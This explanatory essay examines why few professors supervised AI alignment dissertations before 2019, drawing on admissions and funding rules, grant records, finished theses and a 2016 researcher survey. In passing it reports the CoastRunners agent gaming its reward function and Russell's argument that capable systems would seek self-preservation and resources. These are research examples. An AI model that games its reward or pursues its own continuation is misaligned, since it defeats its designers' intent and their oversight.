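# The shortage of faculty willing to supervise AI alignment dissertations before 2019

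## What does a doctoral advisor decide, and what was an alignment thesis in the 2010s?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, especially when the system is very capable. Academic research on it developed during the 2010s, but for most of that decade, students who wanted to write a doctoral thesis about it had few potential advisors. Some joined the few groups that supervised such work, mainly Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and, from 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Others chose accepted topics with some bearing on alignment in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Still others kept alignment out of the thesis and worked on it in their own time.

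A doctoral student needs an advisor (in Britain and Australia, a supervisor), the professor formally responsible for the student's research. What an advisor controls varies by country and by department. The evidence is mostly professors' advice to applicants and universities' own rules, some from 2003 and some from the 2020s. These sources are good evidence of how the system works in general, but weaker evidence of how any one department worked in, say, 2014.

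### Admission, money and the committee

A computer science PhD in the United States takes about six years, most of it spent on research rather than classes. Harchol-Balter (2003), in *Applying to Ph.D. Programs in Computer Science*, put the coursework at Carnegie Mellon University and its peers at fewer than ten courses. By the last couple of years, students usually research a single narrow problem.

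North American professors mostly choose their own students. Professors at Michigan and UMass Amherst describe the usual process in CS Guides' *How Applications are Evaluated*. A committee sorts the applications by broad area and passes the promising ones to colleagues in that area who are looking for students. Fewer departments admit students to the department as a whole and let them find an advisor later. If the committee has no member from an applicant's field, the application can fail before anyone in that field reads it. Probably no department in 2013 had a category for alignment, so an applicant who wrote about little else would have depended on whichever AI professor happened to get the application.

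A professor's decision to take on a doctoral student depends on funding and capacity as well as merit. A professor with two students about to graduate and one grant about to end may have room for only one new student, however many good applications arrive.

British and Australian departments make the supervisor's consent an explicit condition. Under current rules, the University of Cambridge expects computer science applicants to propose a topic and accepts them only if "an appropriate and willing supervisor is available", and ANU tells applicants that they cannot enter without an academic willing to supervise them, however good their application is. Funding often comes separately, through a scholarship or a project that is already funded. At ANU, scholarships generally go to the top 10–15% of applicants. The University of Surrey's *Fully-funded PhD Studentships for specified projects in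 Computer Science* offered up to twelve places for 2022, each with three and a half years of stipend and fees, but students who took a place had to take the project attached to it. The University of St Andrews' *How to apply* lists that route and two others, choosing from projects that staff members say they would support and devising one's own.

In the United States, the advisor often pays the student too. Most American students in the field pay no tuition and live on a stipend, most commonly from a research assistantship, in which a professor pays the student out of a research grant. In Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a professor who had read thousands of applications by 2021 puts the amount an advisor must raise to support one student for five years at roughly $300,000. Harchol-Balter's 2003 figure of more than $50,000 a year comes to about the same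 total over six years.

In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Primary source of support*, 40.1% of computer scientists who finished a doctorate between 2013 and 2017 named a research assistantship as their main support. Another 22.2% named their own fellowships, scholarships or grants, 14.0% personal or family funds, and 8.7% teaching assistantships. These figures leave out students on temporary visas, so they probably understate the importance of advisors' funding. The center's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, which covers 2024, includes those students. It shows that 63.8% of temporary visa holders in computer and information sciences relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, compared with 48.8% of citizens and permanent residents.

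Students without a grant-holding advisor could support themselves by teaching, winning an outside fellowship, or choosing a department that guaranteed funding. Harchol-Balter had friends who taught for thirteen semesters to get through their doctorates. In 2003, Carnegie Mellon guaranteed support whichever advisor a student picked, and UMass Amherst guarantees it for five years.

A student who has been admitted and funded still needs approval for a thesis topic. Columbia University's *Requirements for the Doctoral Degree*, which governs electrical engineering, requires the student to agree on the topic of the thesis proposal with the advisor and then defend it orally before at least three faculty members, including the advisor. UC Irvine's *Roadmap to a Ph.D. Degree* requires a committee of five, chaired by the advisor. An advisor who likes a topic must therefore persuade at least two colleagues,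 who may know nothing about it.

The advisor's influence also outlasts the degree. A graduate applying for academic posts typically needs three to five letters of recommendation, and the advisor's letter counts most. A student who spends years on work that the advisor cannot vouch for may have a harder time getting an academic post.

### What a professor could refuse

From these arrangements it follows that "no professor would supervise it" can describe at least four different situations.

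The bluntest way to turn down an alignment dissertation is to refuse to admit the student. Cambridge and ANU reject an applicant if every suitable supervisor declines. An American department can reject an applicant without anyone forming a view on alignment, because the application went to the wrong reader or the grant money had run out.

A professor may also accept a student but decline to pay for the topic, even without being hostile to it. A professor who spends a computer vision grant on something else has to explain that to the funder. The student can instead be funded through a fellowship, teaching or a departmental guarantee.

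A student whose fellowship covers everything still needs an advisor to agree to the topic and chair the committee, and the advisor still gives up time that could go to someone else. Columbia's rules distinguish supervision from funding. A student who has passed the qualifying exam but finds no advisor in the chosen area "willing to supervise them and/or support them" may move to another area without retaking the exam. The rule is humane, but the remedy it offers is a change of topic.

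A professor who agrees to everything else may still be unable to give expert guidance. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, was written after the 2010s and mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who took his PhD at Berkeley. He argues that testing a research idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student with a good mentor gets feedback on ideas every week instead of twice a year. An advisor from outside the field can provide some of this guidance. Gleave would ask ordinary AI researchers whether an idea is tractable and technically interesting, and safety researchers whether it matters. A student in a department without safety researchers has no one there to ask the second question.

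Having a fellowship can also reduce the guidance a student gets. A professor writing in Parenthetically Speaking warns that an advisor who is not paying for a student may stop thinking about that student, who then drifts until the fellowship runs out. A student who relied on a fellowship for the freedom to work on alignment faced this risk in addition to the others.

The number of willing professors depends heavily on what counts as willing. Gleave says that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on pretty much any topic. Counting every hands-off advisor would give a far higher number than counting only professors who would recruit a student for alignment, fund the work and know enough to criticise it.

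### What "alignment" meant

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the plainest example of the problem. It describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and the rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and they assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish quickly.

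Instead of finishing the race, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

Suppose the course has *n* targets, each worth one point, and a boat that races to the finish can hit each of them once, for at most *n* points. A boat that circles earns three points a lap, so it draws level after *n*/3 laps and keeps gaining for as long as the game lasts. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, meaning the behaviour that earns the most reward. The agent had learned the task it was given, but that task was the wrong one, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped and might have found the lagoon sooner.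 For this reason, people who expected AI systems to become much more capable thought the problem would grow.

OpenAI drew the general lesson that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use something easier to measure. To address this, the researchers suggested having the agent imitate human demonstrations, having people rate its behaviour, or having it learn from many similar games what games usually require. All of these were already respectable subjects in machine learning, so a student could have written a thesis on any of them without using the word "alignment".

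In the 2010s people often used "AI safety" to mean alignment, though the term properly covers the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a study guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, referred doctoral students to four documents on open problems. Two have "aligning" or "alignment" in their titles, a third has "safety", and the fourth refers to "robust and beneficial" AI. A search of thesis titles for "alignment" would therefore miss relevant work.

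### Three kinds of thesis

A student who cared about alignment could end up writing one of three kinds of dissertation, and each required something very different from an advisor.

One kind of alignment thesis was openly about alignment. A student might ask, for example, how to design an agent that does not exploit errors in its own reward function, and give that as the reason for the work. The student needed nearly everything a professor could refuse, including a committee willing to treat the question as legitimate.

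Students could much more easily find an advisor for a thesis on a machine learning topic chosen for its relevance to alignment. Suitable topics included learning from human feedback and robustness, which is the ability of a learned system to keep working when its data are corrupted, attacked or unlike its training data. The advisor could fund such a thesis from an ordinary grant, and supervise it and justify it to colleagues like any other project. The student's concern about alignment affected only the choice of topic, and the advisor did not have to share that concern or even know about it.

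Finally, a student could write a dissertation on something else and work on alignment on the side. The advisor only had to tolerate how the student spent the remaining hours. Gleave similarly advises later students to spend their early years working on other people's projects, including ones unrelated to safety, while reading about safety in the background.

The boundaries were not sharp, and a student could cross them. In 2016, Leike advised students to do a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a related discipline, and to turn to safety only once they were comfortable in that field, for instance in the final one or two years. A thesis that followed this plan might have two chapters on standard reinforcement learning and one on alignment.

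Anyone can find an openly alignment-focused thesis in a library catalogue. For a thesis on robustness, only the student's own account can show whether alignment was the reason for choosing the topic. Alignment work done on the side may not appear in the dissertation at all. Any count based on titles will therefore overrepresent students who found a sympathetic advisor and understate how many wanted one.

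### The order of events

Which of these options a student had depended on the year. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more capable than people could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The first dedicated round of research grants followed in 2015. In June 2016 a group of researchers, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out safety questions as machine learning problems, and in August CHAI opened at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

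These dates are close together relative to the length of a PhD. American departments take applications late in the year before entry. Someone who read Bostrom in the autumn of 2014 and applied at once would have started in 2015, a year before CHAI existed, and finished around 2021. The first students who could apply to Berkeley because of the center did so in late 2016 and arrived in 2017. So only two entering classes before 2019, those of 2017 and 2018, could have considered CHAI when choosing where to apply.

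## How many faculty would supervise alignment work before 2019?

Indirect evidence suggests that by the end of 2018 between five and ten professors worldwide would knowingly have supervised a thesis openly about alignment, up from perhaps one to three in 2014. At least several dozen would have supervised a related thesis in machine learning. These figures are rough, because nobody appears to have counted such professors directly. They are based on what people in the field wrote, lists of places to apply, grant records and finished dissertations, and they depend on judgements about what counts as alignment.

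### What people in the field said

The most direct testimony is from Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit near the Berkeley campus that studied alignment. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, he urged students to apply to Berkeley and offered to find a supportive advisor for anyone who got into its PhD programs in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics. He wrote that he could not have offered this with confidence two years earlier, because it was "pretty hard to find tenured faculty" who would accept a student to work on alignment.

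Critch's appeal is undated, but it almost certainly dates from autumn 2016. He described CHAI, which opened that August, as "just forming", and said that application deadlines were approaching. He also named MIRI as his employer, and his *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (2016) lists him there in 2015 and 2016. "Two years ago" therefore means about autumn 2014, just after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

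Critch knew Berkeley well, having finished a doctorate in mathematics there in 2013. But he spent part of 2014 and 2015 as a stock trader in New York, so his account of 2014 may be partly secondhand. He was also recruiting, and a bleak picture of the past made his offer look better. He mentioned only tenured faculty, though assistant professors can supervise students too.

Critch thought that "more and more senior academics" were becoming interested, yet he still expected Berkeley students to need his help finding them. He limited his offer of help to people Berkeley had already admitted, so it did not help applicants whose chances of admission depended on a professor recognising the value of alignment research.

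The Lifeboat Foundation's *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time* claims more broadly that no graduate program in "long-term AI safety" existed anywhere in the world. The post is undated, but it describes job openings at Berkeley as still to come, so it was probably written before CHAI opened or shortly afterwards. Its claim could be true even if a few professors were willing to supervise alignment work. Hutter, for example, could supervise alignment students at ANU without a special program.

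### Where students were told to apply

In August 2016 Leike listed 15 academic groups and four company laboratories where people interested in AI safety could apply for internships or PhDs. The company laboratories were Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and OpenAI. He named eleven professors across ten of the academic groups, including Russell at Berkeley, Hutter at ANU, Percy Liang at Stanford and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT. For the other five, at Montreal, Alberta, McGill, Toronto and Princeton, he gave only the university or the research group.

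Leike did not claim that anyone on this list of 15 groups had agreed to supervise alignment work. He told readers to check how each group's research related to their own interests, and he warned them not to email everyone. Most of the groups were simply strong in machine learning, which fits his advice to gain expertise there before turning to safety.

By that August, at least two of the 15 had published on alignment itself. Russell and his students had written about agents that learn their goals from a person, and Hutter and his students about agents that interfere with their own reward. Liang at Stanford and a researcher at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, had grants for safety research. Other groups on the list may also have had relevant papers.

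Leike also acknowledged that the list left people out, and it may differ from the one students saw in 2016. The page now recommends a reading list from CHAI and has an April 2024 notice pointing readers to newer material.

### The first grants, in 2015

Grants are better evidence of willingness than a list of places to apply, because a professor has to ask for the money and describe the work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first grant round dedicated to AI safety in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes 37 awards worth about $7 million, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Of these, 32 funded research projects, one funded a policy center under Bostrom, and four funded conferences and education.

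Professors of computer science led sixteen of the 32 research projects, counting by the posts they held at the time. That is many more than "pretty hard to find" would suggest, but most of their projects were not about alignment in the strict sense.

Going by the summaries, eight of the 32 were:

- Russell, Owain Evans and Kaj Sotala proposed work on how a system could learn human preferences, values or moral concepts.
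- Paul Christiano wanted a system to act as its human operator would have chosen, without the operator having to make every decision.
- Benja Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar, Bas Steunebrink and Seth Herd studied whether an agent would stay safe, or keep its original goals, as it learned, modified itself or became more capable.

Only one of these eight people, Russell, was a professor, so in 2015 FLI found more people who wanted to do alignment research than professors who wanted to lead it. The other seven were students, university research staff, or researchers at institutes and nonprofits. Several could have given a doctoral student useful advice, but they could not normally have admitted the student or chaired the thesis committee.

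A looser definition would add four professors, bringing the total to five. Daniel Weld proposed planning algorithms that could recognise harmful side effects, and Vincent Conitzer and Francesca Rossi each proposed building moral considerations into automated decisions. Liang's project was partly about systems that perform well on tests without capturing the human values behind the desired outputs.

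The remaining computer scientists worked on a wide range of subjects. Thomas Dietterich, for instance, proposed algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not anticipated, act cautiously and ask people for help. A student who cared about alignment could have written a useful thesis on that. Michael Wellman's project, on the risks that automated traders pose to financial markets, would have been a less obvious choice.

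The nearly 300 applications probably don't show a large hidden supply of supervisors. The call also covered law, policy and economics, and some applicants were not professors. New funding also attracts people whose interest depends on the money.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 to the round. When it reviewed the results in 2017, it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It singled out only 13 of the 37 projects. It thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth, and it mostly avoided naming them.

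The grants were also small. Many ran for three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI paid out the multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and feedback from some recipients suggested that this made hiring harder to plan. A professor could therefore win a grant for safety research and still be unable to promise a new student funding for a whole PhD.

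Russell's award was larger than most, at $342,727 (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, 2016). Over three years, that is about $114,000 a year, enough to support one student and perhaps two, but an American doctorate takes about six years.

Hutter was already supervising students who worked on alignment in 2015, but he was not among that year's grant recipients. A count based on grant records can therefore omit even one of the best-known supervisors in the field.

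### More money for professors, 2017–2018

FLI's second round was smaller and narrower. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants, announced in July 2018. Three went to computer science professors whose projects were fairly clearly about alignment. Hutter received $276,000 to study the "control problem" for a theoretical model of universal AI. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 for work that included learning models of people's preferences, and her colleague Stefano Ermon received $100,000 for "value alignment".

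Peter Stone at Texas and Tenenbaum at MIT are borderline cases. Stone's project combined moral feedback with what the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* calls ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate without agreeing on a method beforehand. Tenenbaum's was about fair cooperation. Including both gives five professors, the same as the loose count for 2015. The strict count rose from one to three, even though the second round funded far fewer projects.

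Ermon received FLI funding in both rounds. In 2015 he proposed methods of probabilistic reasoning with guarantees about the quality of their results, and in 2018 his project had "alignment" in its title. FLI had also changed its call. Its cofounder Viktoriya Krakovna described the 2018 round as more narrowly focused on the safety and strategy of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. We can't tell from the titles alone how much of the change in Ermon's proposals came from a growing interest in alignment and how much from FLI's narrower call.

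The clearest record of a professor receiving money to supervise this work is from 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students at Stanford to work on "AI safety and alignment". The grant came to roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year, several times the typical FLI budget, and lasted for most of a PhD. One of its stated aims was to build a pipeline of younger researchers. Open Philanthropy planned a number of similar grants to leading AI researchers, so Liang's may not have been the only one.

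Other awards show how loosely a funder could define the field. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr on machine learning security, the study of how badly a learned model can fail in the worst case. The funder considered this a promising way to ensure that models do "the right thing". The grant does not show that Boneh would have accepted a student who proposed a thesis on superintelligence.

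Open Philanthropy supported some doctoral students directly, including Felix Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich, who worked with Andreas Krause and Angela Schoellig on reinforcement learning for robots that must stay within safe limits while they learn. In 2018 it also recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two other early-career researchers.

### Finished theses

A completed dissertation means that at least one professor agreed to supervise it. The table below lists four people who worked on alignment or AI safety in the 2010s and finished a doctorate by 2018. The list is partial because library catalogues do not sort dissertations by their relevance to alignment.

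| Author | University | Advisor | Year | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | ANU | Marcus Hutter | 2016 | *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Umesh Vazirani | 2017 | *Manipulation-Resistant Online Learning* |
| Tom Everitt | ANU | Marcus Hutter | 2018 | *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Percy Liang | 2018 | *Robust Learning* |

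Only Everitt's thesis refers to the safety of very capable AI in its title. Leike wrote on the theory of reinforcement learning and Steinhardt on robustness. Christiano wrote on online learning, in which an algorithm learns while making a series of decisions, although FLI had funded him in 2015 to study human oversight of AI. Evans had finished at MIT in 2015 with a thesis on inferring preferences from behaviour, a subject close to alignment, but he was in the linguistics and philosophy department.

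Timing partly explains why there was only one openly titled thesis. An American student who finished in 2018 had usually started by about 2012 or 2013, before *Superintelligence*, the FLI grants or CHAI. Finished theses are therefore better evidence of which advisors were available early in the decade than of how many would have agreed in 2018.

### A range for each kind of thesis

Based on the records, about five professors, at minimum, would have supervised a thesis openly about alignment at the end of 2018: Hutter, Russell, Liang, Ermon and Sadigh. Each had supervised such work or had money for it. The total could plausibly be as high as ten or so, counting Stone, Tenenbaum and a few others who left no clear record, including recipients of Open Philanthropy's other grants. For 2014, one to three professors seems a reasonable estimate. Hutter is the strongest case, Russell is a likely one,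 and Critch's recollections suggest there were few others.

Estimates of the whole field's size make a much higher number unlikely. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 30 people did technical AI safety research in 2017, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). Many of them worked outside universities. AI Impacts (2017) reported seven research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016 and the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at DeepMind, with perhaps one or two more at OpenAI and Google Brain. That would leave fewer than twenty people elsewhere, including students and postdocs. Todd's figure is a recollection from 2022 and probably leaves out professors who spent only part of their time on safety, but it is hard to reconcile with fifty professors openly supervising alignment work.

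Even ten willing professors, each with room for one new student a year, could have taken only ten students a year. Alignment applicants would have had to compete for those places with everyone else who wanted to work with the same professors.

Finding a supervisor was much easier for a thesis on an accepted machine learning topic with some relevance to alignment. The two FLI rounds, the professors Leike named and the Open Philanthropy awards described above include about thirty different professors in computing and neighbouring fields. Some worked on subjects of little use to an alignment student. But these sources cover only people who applied for particular grants or were noticed by a few people in the field, and they miss most of the professors who supervised work on robustness, interpretability (research on understanding what a learned system computes) or safe reinforcement learning.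 The true number was at least several dozen and quite possibly more than a hundred.

Nobody recorded how many professors would have tolerated a student who wrote about something else and studied alignment in the evenings.

The later lists are much longer. By 2022, students looking for an alignment supervisor could turn to CHAI and at least six individual professors known to be interested in taking them on. An undated but more recent list, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, has 58 names. These are only potential supervisors, and they include people who work on interpretability, security and truthful AI, so the list should be compared with the several dozen above, not the five to ten. By 2025, roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, about twenty times Todd's figure for 2017.

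Of the eleven professors whom Leike named in 2016, only Russell and Michael Osborne of Oxford are among the 58. The 58 also include two professors, Steinhardt and Tramèr, who were doctoral students for most of the period before 2019. So part of the later growth in supervision came from students of the 2010s becoming faculty, which could not have happened much sooner.

### Why 2019?

The end of 2018 is a convenient cutoff because several changes had begun by then but had produced few graduates. CHAI had been open for a little over two years. Liang's grant was in its second year, and the projects in the Future of Life Institute's second grant round had started only that September. The institute's call for that round, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, already described a field that had expanded since 2015.

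There is little sign of a sharp change in 2019 itself. Critch saw interest growing in 2016, and grants to professors became larger in 2017. Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at CHAI, said in November 2021 that safety work had become generally acceptable in ordinary laboratories "in just the past few years". She was speaking at a panel held by AI Safety Support, an organisation for people entering the field. When she applied, all the laboratories where she wanted to work were in top programs, and she was not sure that this would still be true. David Krueger, a professor at Montreal, gives a vaguer and perhaps later date, saying in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

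The change was also uneven. Stephen Casper, another student on the 2021 panel, thought that many universities had supervisors doing relevant research, whether or not they called it AI safety. Pablo Moreno, also on the panel, said that at his university "no one really knows about AI safety".

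## Why did so few faculty take on alignment theses?

Professors may have been unwilling to supervise alignment theses, unable to do it well, or seldom asked. All three could be true, but each would have left different evidence. Unwilling professors would have turned students away even when they understood the topic and could fund the work. Professors who lacked only the means would have agreed once someone supplied money, methods and places to publish. If few students asked, we should find few accounts of refusal, and professors who wanted alignment students should have had trouble finding them.

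The available evidence consists of one student's detailed recollections, a survey of researchers, a leading sceptic's later explanation of his views, and labour-market data that economists gathered for other reasons. The best evidence would be the emails that students sent to professors before 2019 and the replies, but nobody seems to have collected them.

### A sceptical lab in Montreal

David Krueger came to the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, a field he chose largely because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or had not thought about the question. He found that most had not thought about it.

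At first Krueger kept his views to himself because he did not know how people would take them. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI surpassed people. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and by his account everyone at the table looked at him as though he were crazy.

Arguments became frequent after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger's supervisors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who attributed the worries in the press to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the risk and posted the interview to his research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter*. The letter was hardly alarmist; it called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Krueger replied that he agreed more with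 the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger thought the arguments against him were poor. He remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. He also says that at first virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. This is one participant's memory of a quarrel, and he believes events have proved him right. But Bengio evidently argued with him at length in front of the whole group, which suggests that the subject was not taboo.

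In 2026, however, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the risk of extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He was urging the committee to help stop the development of superintelligence, and he was describing the field over more than a decade rather than one laboratory. A student could also write a thesis on learning a reward function from human feedback, for example, without mentioning extinction.

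Krueger's career fits badly with the idea that professors shut out students interested in alignment. By his account he raised the subject at every opportunity, and Bengio supervised him despite being sceptical. Alex Turner, another student of the period, also disagreed with his advisor. Krueger stayed in Montreal for a doctorate, told strangers at conferences that he worked on AI safety, and is now a professor there. But he had come to study deep learning, so he could be admitted without anyone approving alignment as a thesis topic. Krueger, who has since testified to parliament about the subject, is also a poor guide to students who were easier to discourage, since they would have picked another subject or left.

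Attitudes improved within a few years. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of the period, Krueger says that Bengio moved quickly from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should think about it, though he considered other problems more pressing. By 2016, researchers outside Krueger's lab mostly heard him out politely and then changed the subject, as if he belonged to a cult. Many saw alignment as speculative research of no clear value, but thought it acceptable for someone to work on it. A professor with that attitude might well have let a determined student write about alignment, but would have had little reason to recruit one.

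### What researchers said when asked

Krueger's experience might have been peculiar to Montreal. The broadest check on this is a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 352 who responded (21%), 82% worked in academia. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely than others to reply.

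Some of the questions concerned Stuart Russell's argument that the danger of highly advanced AI comes from its ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of an objective that does not quite match human values. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, because doing so does not hurt the objective and may help. A delivery robot whose only objective is speed, for instance, has no reason to limit noise, fuel use or risk to pedestrians. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it finish its task.

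| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, very important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%, less 41%, as valuable 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, as hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |
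| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less 5%, less 6%, about the same 41%, more 35%, much more 12% |

About 70% of respondents thought that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. A professor could hold both opinions, and so might agree with an alignment student that the problem mattered but still give the lab's only free place to someone else.

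The same figures make it unlikely that unwillingness alone kept the number of supervisors so low. If a fifth of the 1,634 authors were professors, which is a guess, and they answered like everyone else, about 27 would have rated Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and about 120 at least as valuable. Both numbers are far above the estimated five to ten supervisors for openly alignment-focused theses at the end of 2018, though not everyone who valued the problem would necessarily have supervised a thesis on it. The numbers also cover only people who published at two conferences in a single year.

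Professors may have answered differently from other respondents, though. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so many were probably students or postdocs. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,740 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,530 citations in a random sample of people who had not replied. Grace and colleagues called these differences small. They found that seniority did not predict when people expected AI to overtake humans, but that is a separate question from whether alignment deserves a student's time. Each respondent received only some of the questions, so the percentages are based on fewer than 352 answers.

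People who followed the field disagreed about what the survey meant. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, who ran the survey with John Salvatier, took the results as confirmation of "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. She noted that public statements could not show whether worried researchers were a loud minority or the visible part of a much larger group.

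Some years later, in an online discussion, someone cited the survey against the claim that "safety" and "value alignment" were toxic words among machine learning researchers. Another participant replied that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or those who work in it, and that people can call a problem important without wanting anyone to work on it now. The claim about toxic words rested mainly on one researcher's experience in the field since about 2016.

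Both sides could be right. People probably reveal their private opinions more accurately in a confidential questionnaire, but everyday talk better shows what they will defend in front of colleagues. Supervision involves both, because an advisor has to persuade a committee. So a professor who privately agreed with Russell might still have steered a student away from the subject.

Nearly half of respondents wanted more safety research, but the survey defined it broadly enough to include interpretability, policy research and the formal verification of AI systems (proving mathematically that they behave as specified). A respondent could want more of all these and have no interest in supervising a thesis on superintelligence.

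### The sceptics' reasons

Andrew Ng, another prominent machine learning researcher, compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio gave a fuller account of his reasons in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), after he had changed his mind. He recalled thinking that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from existing methods, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for it. He was glad that some people studied safety, but was content to continue his own research.

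The last assumption matters most for a thesis. A student who spent 2014 to 2020 designing safeguards for a machine that would arrive in 2060 would have had to guess how it would work, and a wrong guess could make the thesis useless. On this view, waiting does little harm and may help, because researchers in 2050 will know what kind of machine they need to make safe.

Many of Bengio's colleagues expected long delays too. The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents thought it unlikely that AI systems doing their own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Anyone who expects gradual progress can also expect time to notice and fix problems. Of the 74 respondents who described something the public misunderstood, 13 said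 that people underestimated how far off general AI was at the current rate.

But as the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out when discussing the survey, someone can believe both that AI is a long way off and that preparation must begin at once. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since. That suggests the work needs a long lead time, but a cautious advisor could also have concluded that a problem unsolved for more than fifty years was a bad choice for a student with six years to finish.

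By 2023, Bengio no longer believed that human-level AI was far off, and was 90% confident that it would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He also thought it likely that GPT-4's progress came mostly from more computing power and more or better training, not from new design principles. This undercuts the assumption that advanced systems would be too unfamiliar to study in advance, though a professor choosing students in 2014 could not have known any of this.

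Another complaint was that the subject was too vague to produce results. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that critics often dismissed *Superintelligence* as "philosophy", as though that were enough to refute it. Calling the book philosophy doesn't refute it, but a computer science committee does need something it can check, such as a theorem, a measurement or an algorithm that outperforms earlier ones. A student who proposed in 2014 to work out how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals might have finished with only a better description of the problem, so a professor could turn down the proposal out of concern for the student.

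This objection is much weaker against narrower questions. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Jan Leike, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a reward function. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways that the network scored highly. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike explained one way this could fail. If people stopped giving feedback, the robot could drift into behaviour unlike anything they had judged, and the network would still assign rewards with high confidence even though they were no longer reliable. A student could have written a good thesis on this problem, since it is precise and anyone can inspect the results.

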